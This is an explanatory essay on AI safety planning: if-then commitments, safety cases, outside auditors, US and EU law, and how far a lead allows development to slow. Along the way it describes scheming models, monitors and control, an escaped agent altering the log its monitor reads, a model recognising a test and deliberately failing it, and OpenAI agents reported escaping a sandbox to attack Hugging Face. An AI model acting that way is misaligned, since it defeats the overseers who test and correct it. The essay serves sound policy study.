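His playbook covers four kinds of work. One is alignment research, where modest progress might make training accurate enough that models rarely gain by deceiving their supervisors. Even one solid demonstration could matter, such as researchers looking inside a model that appeared cured of misbehaviour and finding it checking every situation for a chance to misbehave unseen. The greatest success would be a cheap method that still worked on systems far beyond human ability.

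Standards and monitoring could begin with a loose voluntary rule. If several leading companies adopted it, the others might find it harder to attract staff and customers. Governments could later copy the rule and hire the people who had applied it. Karnofsky grants that companies could evade it, for instance by picking a lenient auditor, and that it might slow careful companies and let careless ones overtake them.

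A careful AI company could pay for safety research and show others which practices work. With a lead of several months, it could use its first human-level systems for alignment research. Karnofsky considers helping such a company the riskiest item on his list, since a company can nearly always argue that it has to move fast now to do good later. He discloses a conflict of interest. His wife is co-founder and president of Anthropic, and she owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI when he wrote. He has since joined Anthropic.

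Information security is the fourth part. Karnofsky thinks that a handful of very good specialists could make stealing a model slow and unreliable even for a foreign state, and that a few months' delay could matter.

The measures in a playbook can all fail for the same reason. A close race could take money from alignment research, weaken standards, cut security work short, and tempt the careful company to hurry. The 94% in the example would then be far too high.

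### Planning for a short deadline

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025), who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote that models had become so capable that "acting without a clear plan is irresponsible". He thought AI might be able to replace a top researcher at a leading developer by 2027. He then imagined a company that believed this and promised to follow his advice, but would not accept a delay of more than three months.

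He set two minimum goals. The company has to protect its model weights from thieves and from a model that tries to copy itself out. The first AI that greatly speeds up research, perhaps tenfold, also must not be scheming successfully, because the company will rely on it to make later systems safe.

Hobbhahn considers these measures essential:

- **Readable reasoning:** Developers keep models reasoning in language people can follow, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary uses or makes high-stakes uses five times as expensive.
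- **Monitoring:** A full team at each company builds systems that check models' reasoning and actions for signs of scheming.
- **Control:** Developers assume that a model is scheming and limit what it could do.
- **Research on scheming:** Researchers find out how it arises and how common it is, for example by searching 100 million real responses.
- **Tests and security:** Developers need both to know whether the other measures work and to stop anyone from getting around them.

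Less urgently, he wants better alignment training, more basic research, published safety reasoning and a stronger safety culture. The most important part of that culture is for leaders to agree on what evidence would make them pause, and to look for that evidence.

Hobbhahn compares his proposal to adding brakes to a car without even considering seat belts or airbags. He says it also lacks a safety budget, a stated level of acceptable risk and evidence that the different defences would not fail together, among other things. He notes that a company that refuses a longer pause might also refuse to pay more for readable reasoning. One reader pointed out that the proposal omits governments. Much of it is still a playbook because it lacks an agreed reason to stop, although it is better organised than Karnofsky's.

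Joshua Clymer, then at Redwood Research, started from the outcome instead. His *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, published the same month, is about an imaginary developer called Magma that takes extreme risks seriously. Magma aims for one of three outcomes: building AI trustworthy and capable enough to replace its human researchers, including those working on safety; helping bring about a long, coordinated pause; or giving up its place at the frontier, which Clymer calls self-destruction.

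Magma, the company in Clymer's exercise, changes course when AI starts to speed up AI research substantially. Until then, it keeps up with its competitors and spends most of its safety effort on preparation, which means warning others, getting ready to use AI for safety research and tightening security. The exercise is useful mainly because it includes an ending in which the company loses. A developer that cannot imagine giving up the lead has no fallback if its safety work fails.

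How much a plan can achieve also depends on who supports it. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, compares plans that need different amounts of political will. He estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under the best-supported plan and 75% if there is almost no dedicated effort. In Plan D, a small team inside a company has only limited computing power for reducing the risk. The risk estimates are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that a plan written for an ideal government is of little use to a team that has only reluctant support from its company.

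### How far ahead anyone can plan

In 2019, Rohin Shah expected researchers to solve problems as they appeared. He now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an interview recorded for 80,000 Hours in December 2025, he told Rob Wiblin that his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, considers which problems the coming models may cause, and prepares for them. If the team isn't ready in time, the company might slow down, pause or approach governments. Shah thinks it would be "sheer hubris" to believe anyone had already identified every problem with superintelligence.

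He gives an example of advice that changed. Two or three years earlier, many researchers wanted to add papers about alignment to models' training data so that the models could help with the research. Many now prefer to remove those papers, because a model might learn to imitate a malicious AI or find out how developers plan to catch it. A company that had committed itself to the earlier advice would now be following a policy its own researchers rejected.

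A plan that relies on a long chain of steps is also fragile. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* identifies eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on, and argues that the plan fails if any one of them does. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43%. The post still calls Google's plan the best that any frontier developer has published.

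A critic argued in an online exchange with Shah that projects as large as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had early roadmaps of possible solutions to their main problems. The critic wrote that if Google DeepMind has no roadmap for a misaligned superintelligence, it should say so clearly, including to its own leadership. Shah answered that the company does have a roadmap by this standard, in a paper of more than 100 pages, and that nobody outside the company seems to care whether the paper is consistent or likely to work.

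The paper leaves "novel risks from superintelligence" for future work, although Shah recalled that the phrase meant dangers other than misalignment. Fifteen months after the paper appeared, Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still called it the best place to read about their team's overall vision.

In his reply to Hobbhahn, Shah broadly liked the proposed measures but objected to a "doom mentality", in which leaving out an essential measure very probably leads to catastrophe. If Shah is right, a company that misses one of these measures has made catastrophe more likely and should try to catch up, whereas if Hobbhahn is right, it should probably stop development.

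Shah's argument about distant details is stronger, since nobody can specify today how to align a system that nobody can yet describe. But the critic's request for candour is reasonable and would be easy for a developer to meet. A government deciding how much risk to allow needs to know whether a company has a method for controlling superintelligence or expects to find one along the way. The same question applies to other companies. The researcher behind Resolution, a new safety non-profit, told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview that the leading companies' plans were broadly similar and could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would.

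### Writing out "muddling through"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, proposes a test for people with a plan and people without one. As the project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains, someone who supports a policy writes a plausible story, period by period, in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every company and government is still acting in its own interest.

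The test can expose an aim that nobody has thought through, such as beating China to AGI without deciding what the United States would do with a one-year lead. It can also show that a useful policy, such as liability law, misses the main danger. In one example, a developer suspects that the system speeding up its research 50-fold may be misaligned, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The AI Futures Project doubts that liability law would much influence what the developer does next.

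The group also changed its own plans. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause, then realised that much of the technology for verifying one did not exist, so it moved a crash programme to develop that technology to an earlier point in the story.

On the Lawfare podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo likewise said that people who expect to muddle through should describe how. He suggested that the result might resemble *AI 2027*, his group's earlier scenario, in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence and a bad ending.

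A supporter of incremental management might write a more hopeful version. In 2027, AI agents escape from several test environments, developers catch them within hours, and Congress requires companies to report such incidents. In 2028, AI does most of the research at two companies, and new models arrive every few weeks. One company's monitors find signs that a model is hiding some of its work, but the evidence is ambiguous and the other company is only a month behind. The writer has to decide who stops the work, on what evidence and for how long. A believable answer would count in favour of incremental management. It would also include a trigger for stopping and a person with the authority to act on it, which are much of what a plan contains.

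Scenarios can mislead too. The AI Futures Project warns that people tend to think an event is more likely once they have imagined it in detail. A story also doesn't show which of its details matter. One reader objected that political leaders often act out of ego or whim, so a story in which everyone follows their interests may be unrealistic. Kokotajlo admits that *AI 2040: Plan A*, his group's recommended path, is deliberately optimistic about what governments will choose. A scenario can reveal a gap in a plan, but even a convincing one shows only that the plan might work.

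### The minimum contents of a plan

A plan needs an aim, such as one of Magma's end states, or nobody can tell whether it is succeeding. It also needs an acceptable level of risk, because without one people cannot decide how sensitive a trigger should be. Hobbhahn's proposal lacks such a level. A plan's triggers must be observable events, and each must lead to a definite action. BlueDot's *What makes a good AI safety plan* adds that actions need clear owners and timelines.

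The owner also needs enough power to act. Shah's team can advise against releasing a model, but he says Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, makes the final decision. Shah thinks a healthy company shouldn't give its safety team a veto. He may be right while executives and safety staff agree, but a plan has to cover cases where they don't. Finally, the plan needs a fallback in case the first action fails.

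If-then commitments are the usual way to connect triggers with actions. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), describes the basic form, in which a company promises to have a particular safeguard in place if a model gains a particular capability. Karnofsky (2024) later spelled out that the company also promises to delay if necessary. According to *All the labs AI safety plans*, the 2025 policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all followed this approach.

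Loose wording can make such a promise useless. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes commitments that someone might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI appears deceptive, breaks out of containment in a toy example or shows "some degree of agentic capabilities". AI systems have long since met the last condition, but it was so broad that developers could have argued it meant something more serious.

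The following invented example turns a vague promise about escape into one that people could test.

| Part of the plan | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep models under control | No model runs anywhere that the company cannot shut it down |
| Acceptable risk | Low | At most a 1-in-10,000 chance of an escape per year |
| Trigger | A model might be able to escape | A model told to escape, with its refusals switched off, gets out of a copy of the company's test environment at least once in 50 attempts |
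| Action | Pause until it is safe | Within 24 hours, stop training the model and remove its access to tools and networks; resume only after 500 attempts on the repaired environment without an escape |
| Authority | The company | The head of safety orders the stop, and only an independent board committee can lift it |
| Fallback | None | If repairs still fail after 90 days, move the model's weights to offline storage and inform the government |

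The exact trigger matters. If the company stopped work only after five escapes in 50 attempts, a model that escapes in 10% of attempts would pass about 43% of the time. If it stopped at the first escape, that model would pass about 0.5% of the time. But the stricter trigger would also stop work about 5% of the time on a model that escapes only once in 1,000 attempts.

Stating the acceptable risk also exposes a problem that the vague promise would hide. After 500 attempts without an escape, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the company could keep the yearly risk at 1 in 10,000 only if all copies of the model together made a serious attempt less than about once every 60 years. It would need separate evidence that attempts are this rare, or a much longer test.

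The company also has to decide when to test. Shah warns that requiring tests before each release encourages quick tests, because companies want to launch as soon as they can. He would set the trigger well below the danger point, so that a result from last month or from the previous model is still good enough. This works for testing ability, which he expects to grow smoothly with computing power and labour, but not for testing a model's inclination to misbehave, which he thinks can change sharply from one model to the next. If AI speeds up its own development, much more progress will happen each month, so even tests of ability should be timed by increases in computing power and research effort rather than by date.

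### How a company could still evade it

A determined company could get around the testable version too. If the limit were five escapes, it could run the whole test five times and report only the best result. The model that escapes 10% of the time would then pass about 94% of the time. The company could also give the model poor tools or too little time, or call a new system an update to avoid a new test. The model might recognise the test and deliberately fail to escape. The chief executive could also replace a head of safety who ordered a stop.

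The company could also rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did when it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. Shah argues that enough intelligence and pressure "will always get around the rule", unless the rule is so strict that companies refuse to accept its burdens. He would rather have independent experts with good access examine what companies actually do.

Those experts would still need some standard to judge by, and a promise can be useful even if it can be broken. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that he originally wanted such policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, partly because falling short would be embarrassing. He has since changed his mind about specific commitments, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that he supported Anthropic's changes and now prefers aspirational goals. A commenter on the LessWrong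 version of Karnofsky's post pointed to Karnofsky's own report in favour of if-then commitments.

One designer of such commitments is disappointed in them, which counts against them, but less so because he works for a company that had found its own too restrictive. Most ways of getting around a precise promise also leave a record, such as a repeated test, a dismissed officer or an amended policy, whereas a company that has promised only to pause "if necessary" can carry on without leaving one.

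## Proof of safety before the next step, and who checks it

An if-then commitment usually lets a developer continue until a test reveals a danger, so work goes on even if nobody can interpret the test results. A stricter rule would make the developer show that a system is safe enough before taking the next step. American law has applied such a rule to new drugs since 1938.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same for AI. A regulator would list the catastrophes it wants to prevent and set an acceptable probability for each. Developers would then have to demonstrate affirmative safety by presenting evidence that their work keeps each risk below its limit.

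The choice of rule matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose a developer gives a model 100 chances to break out of a test environment and it never does. Under the default rule, work continues because nobody has shown any danger. If the developer instead had to prove that the model met a regulator's limit of one escape in 1,000 attempts, 100 attempts would be far too few, and the developer would have to stop and collect more evidence.

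### Why reactors have numbers and AI models don't

American and European regulators want any failure that would destroy a large airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Wasil and colleagues cite two targets for American nuclear power. Designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and reactor accidents must add no more than 0.1% to certain other risks of death that Americans face.

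Engineers mostly calculate such figures, because they can't observe a reactor for 10,000 years. They know roughly how often pumps, valves and backup generators fail, and they work out which combinations of failures would melt the core. The results can be too optimistic. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have suffered severe core damage (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). That is about one case per 4,000 reactor-years, although all five reactors were old designs.

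An AI model has no parts with known failure rates. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because of "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a model causes a disaster in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, a developer would need to run about 300,000 trials without one. The trials would also have to be realistic enough that the model couldn't recognise them as tests.

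Wasil and colleagues give illustrative risk limits of one in 100,000 for loss of control and for biological weapons made with AI's help, and one in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. They don't specify a time period for these limits. If the limit for loss of control applied to each developer each year, five developers could together run a 0.1% risk over 20 years. If it applied to each new model and the developers produced 50 models a year in total, the risk over the same period would be about 1%.

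Probably no developer could prove today that a frontier model's risk is that low, so a regulator who insisted on such proof would in effect be ordering a halt. A regulator who wanted development to continue would have to accept weaker evidence, such as the judgement of experts who had examined the developer's reasoning, and should admit that this is a lower standard.

### Inside a safety case

A safety case argues that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and sets out the reasoning so that other people can challenge it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to industries where accidents can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends it to decisions about developing a model and using it inside the company, where a dangerous system could do harm before any customer had access to it.

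In an invented example, a developer wants to train a model on a million computer tasks. Its *claim* is that the run has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of damaging anyone else's systems. The *argument* is that damage can happen only if the model tries to get out of its sandbox (the closed environment it works in), the sandbox fails, and a monitor doesn't catch the escape in time. The *evidence* comes from tests in which the model tried to escape in one task in 10,000, the sandbox stopped 99.9% of attempts, and the monitor caught 99% of escapes in time. At those rates, the developer should expect 100 attempts, 0.1 escapes and 0.001 escapes not caught in time, which matches the claim.

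The *assumptions* are that real tasks resemble the tests and that the monitor works as well after an escape as before it. A reviewer *challenges* the second assumption. The monitor reads a log stored on the same network as the sandbox, so an agent that gets out could often reach and alter the log. If half the escaped agents altered the log, the risk would be about one in 20, or 50 times the claimed risk, even if every test result were accurate.

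OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the escape as a reason not to rely on sandboxing alone. The company now combines several layers of protection so that if one fails, another can prevent or limit the harm. A reviewer still has to ask whether a single fault could defeat several layers at once.

Another weak point in the evidence about dangerous abilities is that testers can't ask a model to make a real pathogen, so they give it a safer task that needs similar skills. *Declare and Justify* (2024) asks whether such a substitute is a good measure of the real danger. A model's failure at the substitute is reassuring only if a model capable of making the pathogen would have succeeded. The paper adds that AI systems may notice ways of causing harm that the test designers have missed.

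Wasil and colleagues would therefore also want evidence from inside the model. In one of their proposed tests, a developer trains two models to behave identically, except that one follows instructions consistently and the other does so only when its inputs suggest that it is being watched. The developer must then tell them apart by examining their internal workings. As of 2024, Wasil and colleagues had found no example of such methods producing results that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

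Critics of formal safety procedures worry that people will fill in documents instead of thinking, and this has happened with safety cases. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for 30 years. They had left many hazards unresolved, and the independent adviser had endorsed their work without checking it properly. AI developers could easily make the same mistake by assuming a new model is safe because earlier ones behaved well.

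### OpenAI's rules for its own training

In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest training run because it wanted "more evidence of alignment" first (quoted in Help Net Security), putting the burden of proof on itself for that run. On 28 September it went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

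*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing on a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's guidelines in detail. The team that wants to train a model writes the safety case. Another employee then writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the case and estimates the risk separately, and the team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Staff must also be ready to pause every affected run if they discover something that undermines the case, such as a new security vulnerability.

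The dissent report is a good defence against the Nimrod problem, because it gives somebody the job of finding faults. The veto gives the head of safety a power that Rohin Shah would withhold. But everyone who can use the veto works for OpenAI and may lose money if a run stops. The guidelines do say that auditors should have enough access to check a case.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside the company or by customers. OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thought that fully implementing the September guidelines would vastly improve on current practice, but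 didn't know whether it would be enough.

### What an outside checker needs

Outside checks can cover a company as well as its models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase to mean independent assessment of a developer's safety and security practices. An external auditor might do this at intervals, while an evaluator embedded in the company can follow decisions as staff make them. Government institutes can also test models, and may know things about weapons or foreign spies that private evaluators don't.

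Anyone who checks a developer's proof of safety needs access to its systems. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. The team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what METR publishes but can't veto its findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction.

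Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Their concern is reasonable, but the information they want to protect can be essential for judging a risk. Mowshowitz concludes that developers are giving evaluators some access, but not the full employee-like access they promised.

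Evaluators also need expertise, including knowledge of how a test can mislead them, and enough staff to use their access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents. Large banks, by comparison, have resident teams of examiners, who can draw on decades of experience with the same procedures.

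Independence is harder to arrange. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose who assesses them. Suppose a flawed safety case has a 20% chance of getting past any one evaluator. A company that could quietly try five evaluators and publish only the most favourable report would have a 67% chance of getting at least one approval.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a way to make auditors more truthful. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements.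 Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. A regulator could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way. Their work would be much harder to check, though, because a second auditor can't simply repeat a measurement, as with a chimney, and may disagree with the first about what a model will do.

Even a truthful evaluator may miss what staff know. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with employees, who can tell an evaluator which documents to ask for. Employees will speak more freely if the law protects them from retaliation. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who report a serious danger to the public, but only if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a problem would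 have to rely on more general laws.

An evaluator also needs somebody who will act on a bad report. METR can tell the public what it found, but neither it nor the White House Accord's auditor can stop a training run.

### Amodei's first three principles

Amodei proposed adding that power in an essay of 30 November. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) sets out his proposals. The first would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or begins using one internally. It would also require companies to disclose serious incidents. Companies would share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators instead of publishing them.

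Mowshowitz supports this because past risk reports have revealed embarrassing and alarming things about the companies that wrote them. He thinks an unwilling company could probably game any requirement lawmakers wrote, and says Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and another that it actually works from.

The second principle would require government agencies, or organisations they license, to test frontier models for dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could then block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The third principle would place evaluators, who could be officials or licensed private organisations, inside every frontier company. Amodei bases this idea on bank supervision.

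If the government can block a model's release, the exact wording of the law decides whether the developer has to prove the model is safe or the government has to prove it is dangerous. In an earlier essay from June 2026, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and wanted the government to block or reverse a release if a model did not meet high safety standards. Under that rule, a developer with inconclusive evidence would have to wait. The second principle of the November essay allows the government to act if a model presents an unacceptable risk, so an agency with inconclusive evidence might have to allow the release.

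Anthropic's lobbying is a reason to watch how safety laws are worded. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports a complaint from Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI, who agrees with many of Amodei's proposals. He says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. By the time an agency could prove that, it might be too late to prevent the harm. Amodei has promised to make passing his principles into law a top priority, and Bullock says he would be glad if Anthropic backed a strong bill.

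A regulator's power to test models could also be weakened if it works too slowly. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) includes a critique of a proposed US framework that would require CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Suppose five developers each release a model every eight weeks, and one team takes eight weeks to evaluate a model. CAISI would need five teams to keep up. With three, it would let two of every five models through unchecked.

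Lawmakers could instead keep a model off the market until the agency finishes assessing it, as US law has done with new drugs since 1962. The agency's delays would then hurt developers, giving them a reason to support a larger budget for it. But slow drug approvals have sometimes hurt patients, and slow AI approvals would hurt people who could benefit from a new model. According to the critique, government staff might work faster and more independently than a private auditing industry built from scratch, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess.

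Opponents of regulation and supporters of stronger rules both fear that the industry will capture its examiners. The conservative site Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that the people qualified to audit AI companies mostly come from the same movement as Anthropic, so compulsory audits would give Anthropic more influence over its competitors. Much of the article is insinuation about people's private lives, but regulators could check the parts about funding and past employment. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Companies that help write a standard can make it fit what they already do.

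Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be. They expect case-by-case regulation to let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. This is a strong objection to an agency that approves a model because it has found nothing wrong, but a weaker one to a rule that developers must prove a model safe, because an agency that couldn't judge the model would have to refuse it. Governments under pressure from companies and foreign rivals may not be willing to keep refusing for long.

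### What the law requires now

The European Union has the strongest of the powers compared here. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Companies with the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

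A voluntary code of practice accompanies the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators in most cases. This is close to affirmative safety, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

California's act relies mainly on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, report on new models before release and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded the act, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, but the act gives outsiders few ways to verify what companies publish.

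New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 article on the legal news site Mondaq. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that federal law should go further than both states by requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

| Law | Duty to publish or report | Duty to accept outside checks | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
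| EU AI Act | Yes | If the Commission orders an evaluation | Yes, on the EU market |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Yes | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No | No |

When companies must publish a safety framework but decide what goes in it, they can comply easily by promising little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, note that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules, but still bases its decisions on its older Preparedness Framework.

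To spare small firms, these laws cover only models trained with a very large amount of computation. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations. A critic quoted by Hot Air says that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic used 10²⁵, as the EU does, although today's leading models need about 10²⁷. If so, the draft would cover models trained with a hundredth of the computation used at the frontier, including some from companies that could hardly afford an audit. California also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which protects start-ups better. Lawfare warns that definitions written today may not fit future models, so lawmakers would need to revise any threshold regularly.

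Another gap is the use of models inside the company that developed them. OpenAI says its May framework covers the models it has released, but covers models used internally only in some cases, when the danger is that they might get around human oversight. The EU's power to withdraw a model from sale would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents responsible internally.

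## How to slow down or stop when rivals may not

A law can restrain only the developers it covers. If they slow down, someone else may build the same system first, perhaps with less care. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reprints a July 2026 letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier developers wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

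Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*).

### How much delay a lead can buy

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, and it can be used to convert time roughly into capability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, a rival that keeps working for *t* months multiplies its horizon by 2^(*t*/4). The table shows the results for a rival that starts at 16 hours, the longest horizon METR's tasks can measure reliably.

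| Length of the delay | Doublings by a rival that carries on | Rival's horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.12 | 17 hours |
| Six weeks | 0.35 | 20 hours |
| 60 days | 0.49 | 23 hours |
| 90 days | 0.74 | 27 hours |
| One year | 3 | 128 hours |
| Two years | 6 | 1,024 hours |

Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by stopping for six weeks. The gap between countries is probably wider. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei assumes.

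The size of a lead also limits how much time anyone can gain by slowing down alone. Suppose the leader would reach a dangerous capability in 12 months and its closest rival in 19. If the leader stops for good, the rival still reaches it in 19 months, a delay of only seven. A single American company can put off the danger by a few months, and the United States as a whole by perhaps seven. Amodei hoped in September for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment, which is longer than either delay.

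The leader can gain more time if its rivals also slow down, which they may do unintentionally. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American progress would hold China back, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to steal or to distil, which means training their own models on another model's answers. If this made the rival in the example a quarter slower, it would take about 25 months instead of 19, and the delay would grow from seven months to 13. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against theft and unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

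Theft could erase the whole lead at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's fear that if a company built a very powerful system and then delayed using it, the system or the methods behind it would probably leak. Developers therefore need better security before a long pause, or at least early in it.

### Amodei's September and November essays

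When an open letter asked for a pause in 2023, Amodei saw little point in one because the models were too weak to deceive anyone in an interesting way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

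He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Each company can take the first step alone. The second may need government help because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems.

His November essay turned this into five principles for US law. The first three cover risk assessments, tests and evaluators, and the last two deal directly with speed. The fourth would require a developer that had trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. An agency could extend the wait considerably, and UA.News reports that there would be narrow exemptions for safety work. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

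Under the fifth principle, a law could limit the computing power companies use to make models more capable. Or it could set safety and security standards for each level of capability and let the authorities stop the training or deployment of models that fail them, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains. Amodei prefers the second option. It would not delay a company whose safeguards were ready, so it would slow development only if the authorities set demanding standards and could tell whether a model met them. A limit on computing power would slow careful and careless companies alike, but the authorities could enforce it without judging a model's alignment.

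Anthropic has voluntarily adopted milder measures. Its six-week delay moved the start of pretraining from November to January, and it says it will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by then. It will also wait for an experimental period of 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later ones more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company says the delay helped it move staff into security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Smaller research projects have continued, so Anthropic will recover some of the lost time.

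Some of the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, whose staff spent August to October inside Anthropic. According to Tech Trenches' summary, METR found that Anthropic's models were gaining ability on well-specified tasks at roughly double their earlier rate (estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's use of AI probably accounted for about 80% of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

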